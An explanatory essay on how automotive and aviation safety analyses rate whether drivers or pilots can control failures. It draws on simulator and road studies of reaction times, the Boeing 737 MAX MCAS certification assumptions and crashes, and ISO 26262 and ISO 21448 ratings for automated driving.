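A pass-or-fail test evaluates one fault at one strength, but designers often need to know how strong a fault can get before drivers lose control. CAST, the simulator project that checked the DRIVE assumptions, looked for this point. According to the University of Leeds' *Controllability for Automotive Safety Targets (CAST)*, the university adapted its driving simulator in 2002–2003 to behave like a Jaguar S-type, with funding from Jaguar and MISRA. The researchers simulated failures of the engine management, active braking and steer-by-wire systems to find whether drivers lost control and, if so, at what point. The project aimed to support safety targets for vehicle systems.

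Ellims and Monkhouse needed a target of this kind for the yaw, or rotation about the car's vertical axis, that a faulty in-wheel motor causes. Little data existed on how drivers respond to such a failure, so they looked for disturbances that feel similar. Neukum and colleagues had run experiments on steering faults and found a maximum tolerable yaw rate that seemed to hold across different types of car. Drivers in those experiments responded within 180 to 220 milliseconds. Drivers reacted similarly fast in research on crosswinds, and one wind study gave a yaw limit of about 2.5 degrees per second at 150 km/h.

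Ellims and Monkhouse then injected torque faults into a test car. In one run, the driver began to steer about 0.2 seconds after the fault and finished the correction by about 0.5 seconds. Over 89 runs, reaction times mostly stayed below half a second and did not differ significantly between faults on the front and rear wheels. The car reached the published yaw limit at 600 newton-metres. Repeated runs by one driver do not count as separate drivers in the sample-size calculation, so the 89 runs are better evidence of how fast drivers react than of what share of the population would cope.

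Reaction speed matters because the yaw limit leaves little time. A yaw rate of 2.5 degrees per second at 150 km/h produces a sideways acceleration of about 1.8 m/s². The driver then has about three quarters of a second to react before the car leaves the lane, under the same simple assumptions as for the lane-centring fault, with 0.85 metres to spare and a counter-steer of 3 m/s². That is long enough for a reflex, but may not be for a driver who first has to work out what is happening.

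Monkhouse describes a limit of 30 kW per tonne on the power difference between two in-wheel motors, which comes from Neukum's limits for yaw and sideways acceleration. Power is torque multiplied by rotational speed, so a fixed power limit allows less torque as the car goes faster. For a 2.3-tonne car with wheels of 35 centimetres radius, the limit is 69 kW, which permits a torque difference of roughly 1,700 newton-metres at 50 km/h but only about 580 at 150 km/h. The lower torque limit at high speed is appropriate because the same yaw rate moves a fast car sideways sooner than a slow one.

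Engine control software uses a limit on acceleration in a similar way. It continuously compares the torque the driver requests through the pedal with an estimate of the torque the engine delivers. If the difference becomes hazardous, the software restricts the engine or shuts it down. Engineers base the thresholds on a limit to how much the car may accelerate beyond the driver's demand. At that limit, 1.5 m/s² for one second, the car gains about 5 km/h and travels 0.75 metres further than the driver intended. Within that second the driver can lift off the accelerator and, if necessary, brake.

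For air suspension, which can leave a car at the wrong height for its speed, Monkhouse describes limiting the speed instead. The fault remains, but the car stays within a range that engineers know drivers can handle.

Limits like these are easiest to justify when the right response is automatic. Ellims and Monkhouse report that responses within half a second are almost entirely automatic, and that people respond this way only to events they know well. Braking is much less consistent than steering against a pull. Ellims and Monkhouse cite brake reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds, and drivers in emergencies sometimes press the pedal too weakly or release it. A limit that depends on emergency braking therefore needs a larger margin than one that depends on a small steering correction.

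### Taking over from a hands-free system

All these limits assume that the driver is steering. But car makers now sell level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, provided they keep watching the road. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested this kind of driving on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. Twenty people drove a BMW that imitated a hands-free system. Eight used level 2 systems regularly, and the other twelve had never used one. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat, who had pedals and could grab the wheel, made the car drift towards the hard shoulder twice, first with an urgent warning and then without one.

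Every driver corrected the drift. Reaction times for the 18 drivers with usable video ranged from 417 to 1,435 milliseconds. Drivers reacted significantly faster with the warning, even though they had already experienced one drift before the unannounced one. The difference might therefore have been larger if both drifts had been equally surprising.

The slowest reactions show why limits based on hands-on driving do not automatically apply to hands-free driving. With the yaw fault and the assumptions used above, a driver who took 1,435 milliseconds to react would let the car drift about three metres. Witt and colleagues note that the production version of their system has extra measures against abrupt steering errors, such as gradually reducing the steering torque when it switches off.

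The result also depends on the definition of a pass. Several drivers crossed the lane marking with one wheel, which was harmless because the shoulder was clear. Witt and colleagues counted these drifts as controlled because nobody swerved, crashed or came close to crashing. A test with a strict lane corridor could have failed some of them. The safety driver never had to act before the participant did, but made some stabilising corrections afterwards, partly because some participants steered very hard.

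Good reactions also don't prove that a driver understands the system. In interviews after the drive, 8 of the 18 drivers said that the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving. Seven of those eight had no previous experience with level 2 systems. They had still watched the road and grabbed the wheel in time. People who hold this belief may be careful on a first drive with a stranger in the passenger seat, but less careful on a long commute a year later.

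Researchers call such errors *mode confusion*, a mismatch between how the driver thinks the system works and how it actually works. The term comes from aviation, where a pilot may believe the autopilot is holding altitude when it has switched to another mode. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of mode confusion at the Dutch research organisation TNO. The Dutch infrastructure ministry was considering whether to assess how car and driver interact before approving new models, and wanted to know whether the methods of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, could help. TNO developed a method and tried it in pilot tests.

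van der Ploeg and colleagues distinguish three causes of mode confusion. A driver can misread what the system is doing, for example by thinking that cruise control has slowed for traffic when the car has merely lost speed on a hill. A driver can be wrong about what the system is able to do, such as expecting automatic emergency braking to detect animals when it detects only vehicles. Or a driver can misjudge the safety consequences, as when someone looks away from the road without realising that the system can't handle merging traffic. The drivers in Phoenix who thought the system was responsible come closest to the third cause.

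Mode confusion is difficult to measure. Questionnaires reveal what drivers believe, but people misunderstand questions and judge themselves differently. A slow takeover may indicate confusion, but also tiredness or inattention. Heart rate and eye movements can indicate mental effort, but the instruments can disturb normal behaviour. A drop in performance when drivers are given a second task is only indirect evidence, and the task may interrupt the driving. Van der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough, and the Phoenix results illustrate why. Reaction times alone would not have revealed the confusion, and the interviews alone would have made the drivers look far less capable than they were.

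### Surprise, realism and the choice of drivers

Testers often have to warn participants, for ethical reasons or to explain the task, and warned drivers handle a failure better than the unwarned drivers the rating is meant to cover. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), researchers simulated a level 2 car that silently steered towards a motorcycle in every automated trial. They told participants beforehand that the system was still in development, might cause collisions and required them to intervene. They varied the motorcycle's position among the other vehicles so that participants couldn't learn where the danger would be, but participants could still learn to expect it. The design was reasonable for studying how people supervise automation, which was the study's purpose, but if a pass rate from such a test were used to assign a controllability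 class, it would probably overstate how many drivers could control the failure.

*How Can I Trust You?* describes a design that revealed less to participants. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving completed two drives of about 15 minutes each, then a third in which the automation failed, either early or late. The researchers told them nothing about the system's limitations. Even so, volunteers in a driving experiment are more likely to suspect that something will go wrong than drivers on an ordinary trip.

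Only the first failure in a test truly surprises a driver, but a single reaction reveals little about how much that driver's reactions vary. To measure this variation, *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* repeated the same failures for each participant. Because repetition could make participants practised and the failures predictable, the study used a wide range of failures, from ones that would take the car off the road quickly to ones that left plenty of time. It then fitted a statistical model that separated differences between people from variation within one person, and used the model to simulate the outcomes of hypothetical failures on real roads. This gives far more information about each participant than a single pass or fail, but the simulated drivers are still based on people who had come to expect failures.

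Simulators make dangerous failures safe to test, but they can underestimate or overestimate how well drivers would control a failure on a road. As Ellims and Monkhouse point out, drivers notice a sudden yaw partly through their sense of balance and the forces on their bodies. Drivers may therefore react too late in a simulator that reproduces motion poorly. But people who know they cannot be hurt may also stay calmer than they would on a road. The agreement between CAST's simulations and expert ratings is encouraging, but it does not rule out errors that both methods share.

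Testing on real roads avoids this problem but limits which situations can be tested. Witt and colleagues triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive, no other vehicle was in the way and the shoulder was clear. They had little choice, because a drift towards a lorry would have endangered everyone involved. Their study therefore provides realistic evidence about a fairly benign situation, but not about what happens when the driver is looking at a phone, which is one of the cases that worries safety analysts most.

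The sample-size formula also assumes that the test drivers represent the people who will drive the car. Many studies recruit whoever is nearby. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) had 102 participants, all university students, with an average age of 22.9. A third of them drove less than 5,000 miles a year. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of displays that help drivers notice silent failures, had 48 participants aged 23 to 42. It targeted active drivers who were familiar with automation, because such people are more likely to adopt level 2 systems early. These samples are not faults in themselves, since neither study was meant to approve a car for the general public.

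A manufacturer that based a rating on such a sample could be badly misled. Suppose that a fifth of a car's future drivers are elderly, that 70% of them could handle a certain fault, and that every younger driver could. Then 94% of all the drivers could handle it, which makes the fault C2. But in a test with 299 students, all would pass, and the result would appear to prove C1. Cao and colleagues ask developers to consider age, gender, cultural background and previous experience when choosing participants. This is sound advice, but it leaves few drivers in each subgroup. A balanced sample of 20 drivers might include four elderly people, and if all four pass, the 95% lower bound on the share of elderly drivers who could handle the fault is only 47%.

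## Aircraft standards and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliner certification also considers whether the crew can cope with a failure, but it doesn't rate controllability separately. Instead, analysts consider the crew's ability to cope when they judge how severe the failure is. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 show how much can depend on that judgement.

### Crew workload as part of severity

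Aircraft makers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which examines what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed or misbehaved. They assign each of these failure conditions to a class. The class descriptions below come from the industry guideline SAE ARP4761, as reproduced in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the first 737 MAX crash by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The software levels come from DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software.

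| Class | Effect on the aircraft and crew | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, or significantly more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded or distressed to perform tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million | B |
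| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The US guidance in force when Boeing certified the 737 MAX dated from 1988 and had no "hazardous" class. KNKT's report gives two different targets for "major", and the table shows the one KNKT applied to the 737 MAX.

Whether a failure condition is classed as major or hazardous depends largely on whether the analyst can still rely on the crew. Moving it from hazardous to major raises the acceptable failure rate 100-fold, lowers the software level from B to C, and exempts the manufacturer from two analyses. These are *failure modes and effects analysis*, which traces what would happen if each part failed, and *fault tree analysis*, which works back from a dangerous outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

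The controllability class has its own column in a car analysis, so a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind it. An optimistic view of the crew is harder to spot in an aircraft analysis, because it produces a milder severity class and a reviewer has to look through the assumptions to find it.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. The engines' new housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail. According to KNKT, Boeing needed MCAS to meet a rule that the controls must not become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. MCAS also made the 737 MAX handle so much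 like the older model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. In the original design, it stopped after 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed that this was too little at low speeds, Boeing raised the limit for those speeds to 2.5 degrees. The stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down in total.

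Trimming an aircraft means setting the stabilizer so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. Two full activations without correction were enough to move the stabilizer to its limit. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts nose-down electric trim on a 737, but Boeing had designed the MAX to disable this protection while MCAS was operating.

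### The assumed response and the simulator tests

Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS as major in normal flight. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four assumptions behind this:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unintended movement and could counter it with ordinary control movements.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
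- Pilots would immediately trim away any extra force on the column.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

The relevant procedure was the runaway stabilizer procedure, which includes turning off the stabilizer's electric trim with two cutout switches. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and those assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

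The guidance also included response times. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, explains that test pilots often allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Manufacturers seem to have turned this test-flight instruction into a design assumption. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should have overcome easily.

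JATR found no studies that supported these times. The three-second figure dates back decades, to when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, so their reactions are weak evidence for the same reason as those of warned drivers in a car test.

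Boeing tested its assumptions in a full-motion simulator in 2012. The engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots recovered using the column alone. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the distractions that a falsely high reading would also have triggered. These were the *stick shaker*, which noisily vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

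The evidence for the larger 2016 limit is unclear. KNKT reports Boeing's account that pilots tried the larger low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor, but KNKT itself found that no simulator test reached 2.5 degrees. Boeing also did not simulate repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would trim away each movement before the next began.

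### Three flights with a false sensor reading

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker was active from takeoff for the whole flight of about 96 minutes. The captain knew about the new sensor, and an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit. Even so, KNKT found that the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to work out that they should use the cutout switches. They then trimmed by hand and landed safely.

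The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft on Lion Air Flight 610. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but used the electric trim only after MCAS had run for ten seconds. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming against MCAS, then handed control to the first officer without describing the difficulty. The first officer had been busy with a checklist and trimmed too little. The force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, over the certification limit of 75, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

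Nine days after the crash of Lion Air flight 610, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there. On March 10, 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor began to read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew faced the stick shaker, a master caution alert, and disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. According to preliminary data in the NTSB report, the captain partly countered the first MCAS movement and fully countered the second, which left the aircraft still trimmed too far nose-down.

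The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, so they could move the stabilizer only with a hand wheel. JATR notes that the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabilizer gets further out of position. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft began to dive. All 157 people on board died.

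On both Lion Air flights, the pilots pulled on the column within about three seconds, roughly as fast as Boeing had assumed, but they were reacting to the force they felt without knowing its cause. Contrary to Boeing's assumption, they did not then consistently trim the force away. According to KNKT, the runaway stabilizer procedure did not come to mind because MCAS stopped and started, whereas a typical runaway is continuous, and because the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. A longer reaction time in the guidance would therefore not have been enough. The simulator tests also needed to show whether pilots could identify the problem among all the other alerts.

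### From the crew assumption to a single sensor

Because Boeing had classified a false activation as major, it did not have to perform the failure modes and effects analysis or the fault tree analysis. KNKT concluded that the failure modes and effects analysis could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor. Boeing could have used both sensors, but the major classification did not require it to.

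KNKT estimated from the size of the 737 MAX fleet that an angle-of-attack sensor had failed about once per million hours. That rate easily meets the target for a major condition but is ten times the limit for a hazardous condition. Over a longer record of more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, Boeing counted 25 stick shaker activations, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, or about one per 10 million hours.

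These rates also determine how reliable the crews had to be. If the fault occurs once per million flight hours and may cause no more than one crash per billion, at least 999 crews in 1,000 must recover. By the formula used for driver tests, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 crews without a single failure. At the lower fault rate, only 99 crews in 100 would have to recover, but demonstrating that would still take about 300 crews without a failure. Three flights are too few to establish what share of crews would recover, but losing two of them would be extremely unlikely if 999 crews in 1,000 could cope. Manufacturers do not make this calculation because the required analysis leaves human error out of the probabilities. KNKT criticises this omission because the same analysis often relies on the crew to contain the failure.

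Boeing classed a false activation as hazardous in a less common range of flight conditions. It met the stricter target partly by multiplying the probability of the system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance of an aircraft being in that range. The system could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of 1 in 10 million. JATR objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. The calculation resembles the "salami slicing" of driving situations in car analyses.

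The assumption about pilots therefore replaced the safeguards that were most needed if it was wrong. JATR found that Boeing's own instructions for safe design called for engineers to try to eliminate a hazard, or mitigate it through design features or warnings, before relying on pilot action. It recommended that the FAA check whether each major hazard that depends on crew action could be catastrophic. That seems the right test because it shows what happens if the crew does not respond as assumed.

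### Other causes of the accidents

The hazard classification was one of several causes. KNKT lists nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash and does not rank them. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and investigators could not determine whether mechanics had tested it properly after installing it. The previous crew did not record the continuous stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches in the maintenance log. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on this aircraft because of a software error that Boeing and the FAA had missed during certification.

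Pilots also knew too little about MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the crew manual, and the FAA agreed. KNKT believes that knowing about the system would have improved the Lion Air crew's chances. But it also criticises how the pilots flew the aircraft, used their checklists and communicated, and notes that the same weaknesses had appeared in training. They never declared an emergency, and air traffic control added to their workload with eight changes of heading. The role of the Ethiopian crew is disputed. After Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, US investigators argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures they had.

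Weak oversight made the mistaken classification harder to catch. JATR found that the FAA first kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself and later delegated it to Boeing. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, while the Boeing organisation that certified designs on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500. Boeing also spread its description of MCAS across several documents and did not update the system safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds.

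### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, accounting for every alert that could accompany a fault, and other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show crews which action matters most. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had already found that no method existed for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design.

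The first changes were to the 737 MAX itself. FAA (2021) lists the issues Boeing had to address, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands after a reset. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The European regulator, EASA, followed in January 2021 and also allowed crews to silence a stick shaker that had activated by mistake. These changes make a false activation less likely and leave the crew with less to do if one occurs, so safety depends less on how quickly pilots respond.

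The general rules changed more slowly. JATR had urged the FAA to adopt a working group's 2001 proposals for system safety assessments. EASA had included them in its first rules for large aeroplanes in October 2003, according to NIST's *FAA Advisory Circular 25.671-1* (2024). The FAA revised its requirements in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect in September 2024 and standardises how manufacturers assess systems, including flight controls. The rule targets *latent failures*, faults that can stay hidden until something else goes wrong, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Certification Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024). The FAA also replaced its 1988 guidance on safety assessments in August 2024.

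The FAA's summary of the 2024 rule does not mention how quickly or how well pilots are expected to respond. JATR had wanted the FAA to use scientific studies that account for surprise to set recognition and reaction times, and had wanted manufacturers to justify the times they assume for each failure and all its accompanying alerts.

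## Rating controllability when the vehicle drives itself

The controllability rating depends on people's reactions, so analysts have less to rate as automation gradually takes over the driver's role. A level 2 driver only supervises, and a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. An airliner, by contrast, has two pilots in the cockpit however much of the flying the software does.

### Three assumptions about the driver

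Monkhouse finds three implicit assumptions behind the controllability rating. The first, which comes from the Vienna Convention, an international road traffic treaty, is that the driver is always in control of the vehicle and responsible for its behaviour. The second is that the driver is always part of the control loop, and so knows the state of the car, the road and the surrounding traffic. The third is that a system which detects its own failure can simply shut down and leave the driver to carry on.

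Even modest automation weakens these assumptions. Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed while the driver steers and watches the road. Its failures are easy to control if the driver has enough space and time, which is one reason car makers disable it below a minimum speed. Adaptive cruise control also keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but it usually cannot brake hard enough for a full emergency stop. If the vehicle ahead brakes sharply, the driver has to realise that the system will not stop the car in time, and take over. The system has taken over one task, but the driver now has to monitor it, which requires some understanding of its limits.

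Lane keeping assistance creates a harder problem. It nudges the car back when a distracted driver lets it drift, so the driver who needs it has probably already lost track of the road. If it shuts down after a fault, it leaves the steering to someone who isn't ready to steer. Monkhouse doubts that shutting down is a viable response. Ratings for older functions may also need another look. Engineers rated a loss of power-steering assistance on the assumption that the driver was attentive, and that rating may not hold for a driver who relies on the car to stay in its lane.

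### Supervising a system that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial plant can add to its operators' problems. Monkhouse applies the argument to cars. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can, which tends to be the easy part of the job. The operator keeps the difficult part and must also watch the automation and step in when something abnormal happens. But people are worse at monitoring an automated task than at doing it themselves. An experienced driver steers almost without thinking, so watching a machine steer may take more effort than steering.

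The drivers in Phoenix all corrected a drifting hands-free car, but they met two drifts in a single drive. A production system that failed so often would never reach the market, so their success does not necessarily contradict Bainbridge. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, examined the people who supervise prototypes and concluded that their job gets harder as the automation improves, because a supervisor's ability to catch failures depends on how often failures occur.

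A supervisor's declining attention can cancel out much of the benefit of better engineering. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an early prototype makes a dangerous error every 10 hours and an alert supervisor misses 1% of them, leaving one uncorrected error every 1,000 hours. Engineers then cut the error rate a hundredfold, to one every 1,000 hours, but the supervisor has grown used to nothing happening and now misses half. The rate of uncorrected errors has only halved, to one every 2,000 hours. A controllability class measured on the early prototype would be badly wrong for the later one, even if the fault and the person were the same.

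### Lane centring from level 1 to level 5

Becker and colleagues had to turn these doubts into ratings. They defined 48 driving situations, assessed each hazard of the lane-centring system at each automation level, and kept the strictest resulting ASIL:

| Hazard | Level 1, and level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a driver who is not engaged | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System steers too little and the car leaves its lane | B | D | D |
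| System steers too much and the car leaves its lane | D | D | D |
| Lane centring stops unexpectedly | B | D | D |
| Improper transition of control between driver and system | B | D | D (at levels 4 and 5, only if a human can resume control) |
| Lane centring impedes other vehicle systems | B | D | D |

The difference between ASIL B and ASIL D comes entirely from the driver's attention. Becker and colleagues considered a system that steers too little on a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h, so that the car hits a solid obstruction beside the road. They gave this situation the highest severity and exposure classes, and with a disengaged driver they rated it C3, which makes it ASIL D. With an engaged driver, they rated no situation for the same hazard above ASIL B. Since severity and exposure do not depend on the driver's attention, the engaged driver's controllability must be C1 or better.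 These ratings mean that at least 99% of engaged drivers are expected to avoid harm, compared with fewer than 90% of disengaged drivers.

"Engaged" here describes a level 2 system designed to ensure that the driver keeps attending to the road, for example by monitoring the driver. A car maker can therefore lower four of the five hazards by two integrity levels by adding an effective monitor. This is hard to reconcile with the treatment of software caps on steering torque, which don't lower the rating. Arguably, a camera that checks the driver's gaze shouldn't lower it either. It would be more consistent to rate the hazards for an inattentive driver and then develop the monitor as a safety mechanism to the resulting ASIL.

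Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate controllability for vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5. They chose C3 throughout because some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, and because no regulation required a second system that could catch a lane-centring failure.

### Duties inherited from the driver

Because the lane-centring system is new, its analysts knew that they had to think about the driver. Safety analyses of older parts, such as brakes, tyres and headlights, often date from before anyone planned to automate the car. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) explains that analysts could accept a lower integrity level for a part wherever they assumed that a competent driver would deal with its malfunction. If a company later installs a self-driving system in the vehicle, that system has to do whatever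 the driver would have done.

Some of these duties are easy to overlook. Drivers press the brake pedal much harder when power assistance fails, hold the car straight after a tyre bursts, and find a way to the roadside when debris shatters the windscreen. If the headlights fail at speed, they stop by whatever light there is. If anti-lock brakes time out after working too long on a slippery road, they pump the pedal themselves. Kane and colleagues had noted or personally experienced such interventions, and they warn that people disagree about which ones are obvious.

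If a failure of the brake assistance in everyday traffic could kill, but at least 99% of drivers would press hard enough to stop, the rating is S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B in the table. In a driverless car whose computer can't apply the extra force, the same brakes are rated C3 for controllability, which raises the result to ASIL D. The part is no less reliable, but its original safety argument depended on drivers pressing hard enough.

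Car makers and suppliers do not necessarily share their hazard analyses, so the company that installs the self-driving system may have to guess which failures the driver was supposed to handle. Kane and colleagues recommend obtaining these assumptions or reverse-engineering them. When neither is possible, they recommend analysing the vehicle's components for malfunctions that the automation must respond to, and treating defects reported in comparable production cars as credible because they have already happened. Their examples include a drivetrain that reports the opposite of its actual direction of travel, uncommanded acceleration, and brakes that respond late.

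The second recommendation is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what the installer can imagine. It will still miss faults that drivers handled so easily that no one reported them, and these are the same faults that were given a mild controllability rating.

### Who compensates when nobody drives

Becker and colleagues would rate everything C3 at levels 4 and 5. This conforms to the standard and is honest about the absence of a driver who could help. Rating the whole vehicle this way would also remove the hidden duties, because every part would have to be safe enough without anyone compensating for its failures.

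Changing the controllability rating from C1 to C3, the worst case, raises the number of severity and exposure combinations that require an ASIL from 3 to 9, out of 12 in the standard's table. Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, argue that this penalises suppliers whose products are unrelated to driving automation. Their parts have the same functions and failure modes in a driverless car as in a conventional one, yet the integrity requirements rise, which increases development costs and makes it harder to reuse existing parts. An analyst who wants to avoid the worst-case rating must use another method and give up conformity with the standard.

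Shah and Ibarra therefore want a new definition of controllability that also works where no human can intervene. They acknowledge that it has to preserve the principles behind the old one to avoid introducing new risks. This is difficult because the same failure mode can have different consequences when the car drives itself. If a headlight fails, a human driver slows down and squints. A self-driving car that relies on cameras may lose its view of the road, while one that relies on lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, may hardly be affected.

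Some old ratings would still be justified for their original reasons despite this objection. If a seat heater overheats, a passenger can switch it off or move, whoever is driving, and ISO 26262 counts passengers' reactions towards controllability. For brakes and tyres, keeping the old class is reasonable only if someone has shown that the automation compensates at least as well as the driver did, in which case the analyst is crediting the automation as the controller.

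Kane and colleagues require the automation to supply the controllability that the vehicle's designers assumed, or else a different safety argument. Software can respond to a burst tyre within milliseconds and does not get distracted. It is also far easier to test than drivers, because engineers can inject the same fault thousands of times without anyone learning to expect it. However, thousands of runs with one version of the software, like thousands of runs with one driver, sample road conditions well but test only one controller. Any weakness that the tests miss will be present in every car in the fleet.

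A more serious objection is that crediting the software with controlling a brake failure can hide the brakes' dependence on it. ISO 26262 defines controllability in terms of the reactions of persons. If an analyst extends that definition to software and rates the brake failure C1, the brakes get a lower ASIL, but no requirement obliges the software team to handle the failure or specifies how reliably they must do so. The same fault could also disable the software, as when a drop in supply voltage removes the brake assistance and restarts the driving computer at the same moment. If the fault is in the automation itself, the analyst can credit neither a driver nor the software with controlling it.

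It seems better to rate controllability as C3 in the hazard analysis and account for the automation afterwards, as a safety mechanism with its own requirement, its own ASIL and evidence that it does not fail together with the part it protects. Suppliers may then still be able to develop the brakes less rigorously, which gives them some of the relief that Shah and Ibarra seek, but the reason is recorded and another team is responsible for it.

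### Hazards without a fault

All these answers assume that a part has failed, but hazards can also arise when every part works. For those hazards, ISO 21448 calls the underlying weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstances that expose it a *triggering condition*. If software misclassifies a tar seam in a camera image as a lane marking, the insufficiency is its limited ability to tell the two apart, and the triggering condition might be a fresh seam in low sunlight.

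According to Monkhouse, developers following ISO 21448 start from the specification and design and look for triggering conditions, drawing on earlier projects, field data and lessons learned. They then evaluate the risk of the resulting hazards, for which the standard proposes the scheme from ISO 26262. A standard written largely for automated driving therefore uses a controllability rating that depends on a driver. Under ISO 21448, a hazard can also arise because the human expected the car to do something else, as in mode confusion.

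The standard differs most from ISO 26262 in how developers decide they have done enough. Engineers can fix a broken wire or a software bug, but they cannot list every scene a camera will encounter, so part of the work is to search for hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of and to reduce the risk from known ones. Developers set an *acceptance criterion* that represents the absence of unreasonable risk, and confirm through testing that the system meets it. Monkhouse notes that the criterion can be qualitative or quantitative. It might rule out a specific behaviour, set a maximum number of incidents per hour, or require the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable.

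For levels 0 to 2, the two standards work well together. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a lane-keeping system. No driver can hold the car in its lane against extreme steering torque, even with both hands on the wheel. Preventing that torque is an ASIL D task, but a simple limiter can do it without interpreting the road. Within the limit, the car may still drift gently out of its lane if the camera loses the markings. Most drivers can correct that, so Werling and colleagues rate it C1 and cover it with an acceptance criterion, such as one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours.

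Testers can demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by driving about 3,000 hours without a failure, or 300 hours in each of ten cars, by the same statistics as for driver tests. If at most 1% of drivers then fail to correct the drift, the car leaves its lane uncorrected no more than once in 100,000 hours. Werling and colleagues add that ordinary quality management is usually enough for C1. That is more lenient than the result for lane centring at level 2, where a fatal hazard in an everyday situation still required ASIL B with C1. Quality management would suffice only if the gentler drift also had a lower severity or exposure class.

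### BMW's quantitative criteria

Once the driver may look away, the limiter's simple software can no longer leave part of the problem to the driver, because a gentle drift can be as deadly as a violent one if nobody corrects it. Werling and colleagues faced this problem with BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Their framework was the basis for the system's development and regulatory approval.

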